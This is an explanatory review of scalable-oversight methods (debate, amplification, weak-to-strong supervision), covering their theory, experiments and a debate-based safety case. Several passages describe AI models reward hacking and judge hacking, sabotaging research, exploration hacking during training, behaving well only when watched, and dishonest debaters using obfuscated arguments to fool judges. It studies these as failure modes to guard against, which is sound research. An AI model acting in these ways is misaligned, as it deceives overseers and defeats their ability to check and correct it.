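# When Debate, Amplification and Weak-to-Strong Supervision Can Be Expected to Pay Off

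## The three methods and the three times at which they could pay off

Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision are proposals for training and checking AI systems whose work their overseers cannot fully judge. Researchers at OpenAI published debate and amplification in 2018 and weak-to-strong supervision in 2023. All three belong to a field called scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision accurate when a system is more capable than its supervisor. Researchers disagree about whether such methods become useful with current models, with models that do alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at about human level, or only with systems far more capable than people.

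These methods are needed because of how developers usually steer a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. If an AI model supplies the verdicts instead, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In both cases, the judge is the person or model whose verdicts supply the reward, and training rewards whatever the judge approves of. This works while the judge can tell good work from bad. Once the judge cannot, work that only looks good gets as much reward as work that is good, so training encourages the model to get better at making its work look good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general failure,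 reward hacking, in which a system collects more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the grading. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's blind spot is called judge hacking.

Code is the standard example. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that writes a million lines of code so complicated that no human can reliably tell whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that even with more ordinary programs, human raters often cannot tell from reading the code whether or how it will execute. Suppose a model has written a program of a hundred thousand lines for a hospital, and the hospital wants to know before running it whether it ever sends patient records outside the hospital's network. The overseer can read code,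 but only slowly, and has one afternoon to find the answer.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two debaters, usually copies of one model. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each debater's reward depends only on winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

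Suppose Alice answers that no records leave the network and Bob answers that some do. Bob points out that the crash-reporting module sends the software vendor a report containing the last record the user had open. Alice replies that a filter strips patient data from every report. Bob answers that the filter runs only when a certain setting is on, and quotes the line that leaves it off by default. The judge reads that line and the ones around it and gives Bob the win, after seeing a few dozen lines out of a hundred thousand. Irving and colleagues describe such an exchange as one path through the tree of all possible arguments. If both sides play well, each attacks the other's weakest point, so that path is evidence about the whole tree. If Bob had dropped the crash reports after Alice's reply and claimed a different leak, he would have lost, because under Irving and colleagues' rules a debater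 who switches arguments admits defeat.

The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings but not others. The hospital's question suits debate because one bad line in the program is enough to answer it. Whether the program is *well designed* is a harder question, because the answer depends on many small considerations. A debater would have to give an overall summary and let the opponent attack one part of it, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether that gives the right outcome in general.

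Debate is primarily a training method. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a more compact version in which one player writes a solution, another critiques it, the first rebuts the critique and a judge model gives the verdict. The players first reason in private, and the prompt limits what they then show the others to 150 words.

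Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it; in the hospital example, only Alice would speak. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds two variants. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's. Debate may beat plain consultancy only because the judge hears both sides. Double consultancy also gives the judge both sides, so if debate beats it, the rebuttals must have helped.

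### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the overseer assistants instead of adversaries. The hospital's overseer cannot answer the question outright but can break it up. Which parts of the program open a network connection? What data does each of them hand over? Could any of that data come from a patient's record? With *H* for the human and *X* for the current model, the training cycle runs as follows:

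1. *H* splits a question into subquestions.
2. A separate copy of *X* answers each subquestion.
3. *H* combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train *X* to produce that answer directly from the question.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved *X*.

At first *X*'s answers are useless, so *X* learns only what *H* can do unaided, such as telling whether a ten-line function touches the network. Once *X* can do that, *H* can use it to answer questions about a whole file. *X* then learns to answer those questions in one go, and *H* moves on to modules. *H* with the help of *X* stays a little ahead of *X* alone, so *X* always has a better target to learn from. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who can consult that model. If all goes well, the final model approximates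 what an exponentially large team of copies of *H* would answer, without splitting the question up. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a separate model to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines the answers, which should take far less data than learning the whole task.

The scheme assumes that people can split the questions that matter into subquestions. The 2018 experiments provide no evidence on this, as the paper reporting them acknowledges, because a hand-written algorithm split up the toy problems they used. The training questions must also cover every kind of subquestion that comes up. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues present as an instance of amplification, also trains agents in sequence, but uses each trained agent to help the user evaluate, and so reward, the next one. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes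 lead to larger mistakes in the next.

In the hospital example, the practical difference between debate and amplification is who thinks of the crash reports. With amplification, the overseer has to ask the question that leads to them, while in debate Bob has a reason to bring them up because he wants to win. Irving and colleagues consider this an apparent advantage of debate, but they add that amplification could gain it too by training an adversarial questioner.

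### Weak-to-strong supervision

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the supervisor's signal, so that the verdict on the program is more accurate than any the overseer could reach alone. Weak-to-strong supervision uses the signal as it is, errors included, and relies on the student to generalise beyond it.

Suppose the overseer labels several thousand programs as leaking or safe and gets a quarter of them wrong, and developers train a strong model, the student, on those labels. A student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every one of the overseer's mistakes. But a strong model has read a lot of code, and it probably already represents the difference between programs that leak data and programs that don't. If it does, it only has to learn from the labels which distinction to apply. The hope is that it learns to predict whether a program leaks patient records rather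 than whether this overseer would flag it. Burns and colleagues test this by training a weak supervisor and collecting its labels, training a strong student on those labels, and training a second copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done. The last step is possible only in the experiment, because nobody has the correct labels in the situation the method is meant for.

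A debate that goes wrong leaves a transcript that someone can reread, but a weak-to-strong student gives only its answer, so an overseer who disagrees has no direct way to tell whether the answer is right. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used debates between strong models to help train a weak model, then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels.

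### Near-term, intermediate and long-term payoff

A *near-term payoff* is a gain in training or checking the models that exist now. Examples would be a model trained with debate doing better, on tasks with known answers, than it would have with ordinary feedback and the same computing power and human time, or reviewers using one of the methods to catch more real faults in code about to be deployed. Burns and colleagues note that good results with weak labels would make it more convenient to align today's models. But Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, warned that for the systems of the time such techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome". If the hospital can hire a security expert or test the program on dummy records, a debate is worth using only if it is a better option than either.

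An *intermediate payoff* is an improvement in supervising models of about human level that do alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this step "alignment bootstrapping" and says it is central to the safety plans of DeepMind and Anthropic. The overseer has to judge work such as a proposed training method and the experiments offered in support of it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects more trouble with conceptual research than with empirical research, because conceptual arguments are checked mainly by people thinking about them, which is a comparatively weak check. The evidence for a payoff would be convincing if the same overseers accepted sound research and rejected unsound research, some of it deliberately sabotaged, more reliably with the method than without it, and if the work they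 accepted held up when others built on it. Success on research that can be scored automatically would be weaker evidence, because the overseers would have less to judge themselves.

A *long-term payoff* is a gain in supervising systems well beyond human level across most domains. Leike and colleagues aimed at this from the start and regarded any technique that fails to scale with the system as a stopgap. It is the hardest payoff to observe because nobody knows the correct answers. The closest evidence would be a method that gives correct verdicts on the first attempt across many tasks, while the gap between judge and system widens over several generations of models. Later events, or flaws that testers had planted, would have to confirm the verdicts. Even then, the evidence would support extrapolating to such systems but would not be a direct test.

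A method can be useful at one of these times and not at another. Debate might help today and fail later, when stronger debaters have learned to fool the judge. Or it might be useless today, while people can still check most of what matters, and indispensable later. An intermediate payoff could also lead indirectly to a long-term one. If models supervised through debate invent better methods of supervision, debate will have mattered a great deal even if it never supervises a superhuman system.

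### Stand-ins for the superhuman case

A useful experiment needs a supervisor who cannot find the right answer alone and an experimenter who knows it. Researchers can arrange this in three ways, but each leaves something out.

The cheapest way to run the experiment is to use a weaker model as the overseer. This works for almost any task and any pair of models, and nobody has to recruit participants. But human overseers have what AISI lists as idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and a small model's mistakes may not resemble the ones these cause. Burns and colleagues give two further reasons why their own set-up may make the method look better than it is. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily learn to imitate a human overseer, including the overseer's errors. The large models in the experiment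 had no comparable practice at imitating small ones. Second, the large models' training text contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text and may be harder to elicit. The experiment also fails to test oversight if the large model knows more and isn't trying to mislead, because the small model then does best by deferring to it. Debate experiments avoid this problem by assigning one debater the wrong answer.

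The hidden-text setting goes back to Irving and colleagues, who proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. The debaters can read a source, such as a short story, that the judge cannot, and they reveal pieces of it as they argue. The pieces have to be genuine, since debate is useless if the debaters can forge the evidence. This setting leaves out any difference in skill between the debaters and the judge. In the hospital example, the judge would be a competent programmer who has been locked out of the files. One quoted line can give that programmer the missing information, but it does little for a judge who can't understand the decisive line.

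*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the third arrangement, sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. In one example, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions. People who cannot code then try to get the same performance out of it by some other process. Cotra wanted such experiments on fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, where there is no clear test of success. Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a full design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied. The experts take no part until then, when they check the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that would have worked the first time with no expert to correct it. Their experiment relaxed this design in two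 ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain or inspect it, which ruled out many possible strategies. The researchers also used answer keys instead of experts, so they did not measure how much an expert could have got out of the same model.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and there are none once a model is better than everyone. Cotra replies that if the same tools work in many domains, and for non-experts at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for them to stop working just as the model passes the best human. This argument is persuasive if the model is slightly better than the experts, but much less so if it is far better. Cotra also concedes that the proposed projects are not designed to expose a model that behaves well only because it knows it is in training. A reader of the post was more pessimistic and compared the set-up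 to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer who knows the law. People have worked on that problem for centuries, and the reader would still expect an owner who knows the law to get a better contract.

### Performance gap recovered

Many of these experiments report their result as performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the distance between a lower baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

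$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{lower baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{lower baseline}}$$

Suppose a weak model classifies 60% of programs correctly, a strong model trained on correct labels gets 90%, and the same strong model trained on the weak model's labels gets 75%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means that the strong model did no better than the weak model that labeled its training data, and 100% means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

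The baselines differ between studies, and a PGR figure means little until one has checked them. For Burns and colleagues, the lower baseline is the weak supervisor and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses the same name for a different quantity, in which the lower baseline is a judge who answers without the hidden text and the ceiling is a judge who has it. Suppose such a judge scores 50% without the text, 90% with it and 75% after a debate. The PGR is then 62.5%, although the method's accuracy and the ceiling are the same as in the earlier example. The ceiling in Burns and colleagues' study measures everything the strong model can do, while the ceiling in the debate study measures what the judge could do with full access to the text. When the lower baseline and the ceiling are close together,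 small changes in accuracy also produce large changes in PGR. If they are 88% and 90%, one percentage point of accuracy moves the PGR by 50 points.

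## What the theory promises, and on what conditions

Experiments measure how much a method helps particular judges on particular tasks. Researchers have also tried to determine theoretically how hard a problem a weak judge can settle by watching a debate. Most of this theory concerns debate, but amplification also breaks problems into parts and faces the same main obstacle.

### What a weak judge can decide

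Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Theorists commonly treat polynomial time as the boundary of what is feasible. The debaters had unlimited computing time.

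A judge working alone can decide the problems in the class P, those that $H$ can answer directly. With one adviser, the judge can decide the class NP. The adviser supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, much as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model may find solutions that its judge would never have thought of, as long as the judge can recognise a good one. But some claims have no solution that a judge can simply check. To show that a move in Go wins, one has to show that it wins against every reply. A second adviser who gains by finding the best reply helps here, and if the two take turns, the judge can settle any question of the form

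$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Alice can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge sides with her whatever Bob says. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that can be decided this way are those in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

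Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 169. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 up. The judge checks only that the two numbers add up to 169. The upper half contains only 73, so Bob points to it. Alice splits again and claims 37 from 500 to 749 and 37 from 750 up. The last range contains only 36, so Bob points there. After about ten splits, Alice must defend the claim that a single number, say 899, is prime. The judge divides 899 by 29, gets 31, and gives Bob the win. If Alice had said 168, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and Bob would have had no error to point to. For numbers of up to $n$ binary digits, there are $2^n$ candidates to test, but the debate takes only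 about $n$ splits.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and the example shows two reasons for caution. The theorem establishes that a suitable judge exists for each PSPACE problem, but not that any given person is one. An honest Alice also needs the true count for every range. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of for this takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, so no real debater could play her part for numbers of 200 binary digits.

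### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that debaters have unlimited ability turned out to matter a great deal. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates they ran between people, many about physics problems. They changed the rules to stop evasive answers, ambiguous wording and other tricks, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument that was wrong somewhere without either side being able to find the mistake.

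Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. Quick tests prove that it has factors, and both debaters know this. The dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits the claim in two: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. One half must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. After enough splits, the debate ends on a range that almost certainly contains no factor, and the judge finds nothing wrong.

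Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring case to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find factors therefore proves little. They were more worried that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. By the end, either the answer is true or the debater has collected enough false premises to defend it. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who hears "one of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell you which" has no good way of knowing whether to believe it.

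Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, one can trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own computing resources. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose solutions a judge with access to random numbers can check. They also point out that an expert is often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Much of a very capable model's knowledge may be of this kind. If so, debate would work least well on the questions where supervisors most need help.

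### Two ways around the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having one debater, Alice, write out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, names one step that he considers wrong, and a person checks it. For a computation of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

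People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats a human judgement as a probability. In one example, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob disputes her prediction, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to what she predicted. The saving depends on the conclusion not changing much when the raters' answers change slightly. If a shift of size $\delta$ in their probabilities can move the final probability by up to $K\delta$, the number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$.

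The drawback is the length of the transcript. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account of the same work, a model may solve a problem in a few steps using heuristics it learned from data, while a version that people could check might be as long as the training data. Alice could save effort by giving an outline and expanding only the steps that Bob questions. But this brings back the obfuscation problem, because she can then hide one false step among many that neither debater can assess.

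Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the outline and changed Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that subclaim and Bob gives new estimates. She earns a reward if they disagree with his earlier one in the direction she predicted.
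5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the protocol compares the verdict with Bob's probability.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into $q$ ranges, he can give each a $1/q$ chance of being the one where her claim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick a range where his estimate is badly off, and she gains very little.

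Under the main theorem, an honest Alice earns at least a fixed positive reward on average against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim that comes up and has a *stable* way of splitting the question. If Alice is dishonest, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below a limit. The fewer questions she answers correctly, the lower that limit is. So when both sides play their best strategies, Alice correctly answers nearly all questions of the kind used in training. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

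A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. With four subclaims, $\rho$ is 2 if the conclusion survives the failure of any one of them and 4 if it needs them all. Over ten rounds, training would need on the order of $2^{10}$ debates (about a thousand) to get a useful signal in the first case. In the second it would need $4^{10}$ (about a million), which is no better than letting Bob challenge subclaims at random. Conclusions drawn from many noisy studies tend to survive a failed subclaim, but mathematical proofs usually don't, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims. Alice loses on average with an unstable argument even if it is correct, so instability makes the protocol less useful but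 doesn't make it accept false answers.

Three details limit what this result implies for practice. Bob's computing needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, q, through a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the correct answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. Finally, the theory is still changing. The July 2026 version acknowledges that an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and that three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error.

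### How little the judge has to read

Human time is usually the scarce resource in oversight, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. In their basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob writes down the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's result there and the operation's two inputs. For a computation of $s$ operations this comes to $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 for a million operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which they put at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

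If this held in practice, doubling the size of a task would add about one bit to the judge's reading, and the hospital overseer's single afternoon would be enough. But the judge would be reading single bits, most of which spell out an address, not twenty considered judgements. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, if they were real language models, or if the judge had to answer questions about human values. Because the judge reads so little, the verdict also rests on one step that a debater chooses, and if the judge gets that step wrong, nothing else in the debate corrects the mistake.

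### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours on tasks that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the operators reset the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

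1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because training through debate continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The weakest part of claim 1 concerns exploration. Training can reinforce only the strategies a model tries, so a model could prevent some good counterarguments from being reinforced by never using them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get them. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward more exploration would bring. Another is to keep training Bob against a frozen Alice and check that her reward doesn't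 fall much.

Claim 4 depends on how many bad actions an agent takes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% takes about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the agent chooses those ten to do as much damage as possible, so the case holds only if serious sabotage would take considerably more than ten. They therefore limit it to settings where no small number of actions can cause a disaster. Outside such settings claim 3 also fails, because retraining after a catastrophic error comes too late, so the sketch is mainly an argument for an intermediate payoff, in which closely confined systems do alignment research. Buhl and colleagues consider even that argument "not that strong with current techniques".

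### Systematic human error

Claim 2 depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many training debates, but debaters can learn to exploit a mistake that people make consistently. Irving asks separately whether people would reach the right result if they judged every branch of the full argument tree, and whether debate training reproduces that result. A consistent human bias can make the result wrong even if debate training reproduces it exactly.

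*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a partial remedy. Suppose people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. The rules could then let Bob overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up wherever the errors are.

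The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that, in AI-generated research, optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by measuring errors on the questions that debates produce, but someone still has to know the right answers. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without them. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for comparison. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little, which would base the allowance on how much error the method can tolerate, not on how often judges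 are wrong.

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges could vote. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, develops this into "debate-by-jury" and warns that it can backfire. If 101 independent jurors each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a question gives each juror a 60% chance of making the same mistake, the majority is wrong just as often. Debaters therefore gain by finding questions that most jurors get wrong in the same way. AI jurors have this problem too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine model judges was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

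### Which conditions researchers can test now

Researchers can test several of these conditions on current models. They can plant a flaw in a program and count how often a debater finds it. They can estimate $\rho$ for real arguments by changing the answers to some subclaims and measuring how often the conclusion changes. They can train models under the prover-estimator rules and check whether Alice's reward reaches the level that the theorem associates with correct answers. On tasks with answer keys, they can measure how often judges get the decisive step wrong. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues noted that most debate experiments had used a single set of reading-comprehension questions and had gone only a few levels deep. Much of this testing therefore remained to be done.

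Other conditions concern systems that don't exist yet. Tests with current debaters reveal only the weaknesses in human judgement that those debaters can find, and a more capable debater may find others. Exploration hacking poses the same difficulty. Researchers could train a model to hold back and then try to detect that it is doing so, but a method that catches this model may miss one that is better at hiding.

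Even if every condition held, the theorems couldn't be used to predict when debate would start to work. They describe debaters who have already reached their best strategies, and they don't bound the amount of training needed to get there. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that this training would be feasible. Their evidence is that computers can solve such games quickly when all the strategies fit in a table, which is not true of debate. The theorems also don't show how debate compares with a developer's other options.

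In theory, debate should help more as the amount of work that people cannot check directly grows, provided that the debaters are good enough to find the step that matters. A judge who could read the whole of a short program gains little from being shown the decisive line, but with a million lines it spares the judge an enormous amount of reading. Both conditions can be met without a superhuman system. Programs too long for anyone to review properly already exist, so debate could in principle help in the near term. Whether current debaters and judges are good enough is a question for experiments.

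## Experiments with human judges

### Debates about short stories

The first controlled tests of debate with human judges showed no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another a wrong one, each in at most 500 characters and with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, and could skim the story in that time.

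The workers alternated between three conditions. On the questions with a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' tests of plausibility, about half of the total, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The quotations came from writers on opposing sides, each looking for passages that helped their own case, so competition may have helped bring out useful evidence. But the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had come to ignore the arguments, and workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer.

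These arguments didn't respond to each other, so a central part of debate was missing. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers picked 16 judges who had done well in a trial round, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments alone and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

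*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with questions from the same collection. The study used the hidden-text setting, so judges saw only what the debaters quoted, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. They lost a small part of their score for each extra round. In the consultancy condition, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

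Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Debate therefore recovered 80% of the gap between chance and that ceiling, and consultancy about 56%. Debates were also shorter, with an average of 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The reason for the difference in accuracy seems fairly clear from the transcripts. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent has an incentive to quote that passage.

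The result is less secure than one from a randomised experiment, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between.

Michael and colleagues found a gain from debate where Parrish and colleagues did not, and they suggest three reasons. Their judges couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The judges could also ask questions. And a debate could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. The experiment changed all three at once, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. The two teams also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations chosen by both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who may be lying. Both results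 could hold if most of the benefit comes from having both sides choose the evidence.

Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, in place of the human debaters. Judges were right about as often in its debates (78%) as in its consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). With skilled people instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate (84% rather than 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% rather than 80%). Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will become more valuable as models get better at arguing. This claim is important for predicting when debate will pay off, but neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4 also quoted far less of the story than the human debaters did. *Debating with More Persuasive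 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* later reported gains for human judges with model debaters in the same setting.

### Judges who start out wrong

Fictional stories have the advantage that judges don't know the answers in advance. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Overseers of real systems usually have opinions already, and some are wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and 121 hard-to-assess claims about it that experts had checked against scientific articles. Debate improved the judges' accuracy and did better than consultancy. But most people had heard a good deal about the pandemic, so these judges may have been harder to persuade than people judging an unfamiliar technical question.

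In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. They collected 507 judgements, one per participant, under five conditions. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used the answers to get roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, randomly dropping some responses where one group was too large.

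Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the false one. Participants gave their answer and their confidence in it, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and then answered again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

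This design has two advantages over a plain test of accuracy. Each judge's first answer shows what that person believed beforehand, so prior knowledge cannot pass for an effect of debate. And because many judges start out right and many start out wrong, the experimenters can count both the people whom a debate corrects and the people whom it misleads. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of people:

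| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The rise in accuracy after debate was significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Because the debate group started below 50%, unsure judges who simply guessed again would also have raised its accuracy towards 50%. But guessing would change right answers about as often as wrong ones, and in the debate group 35% of the judges who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. With consultancy the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant changed judges' answers without making them more accurate. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point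 scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

The final accuracy is less impressive than the gain. After reading the debate, judges were right in 53 of 92 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. Accuracy among judges who began with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

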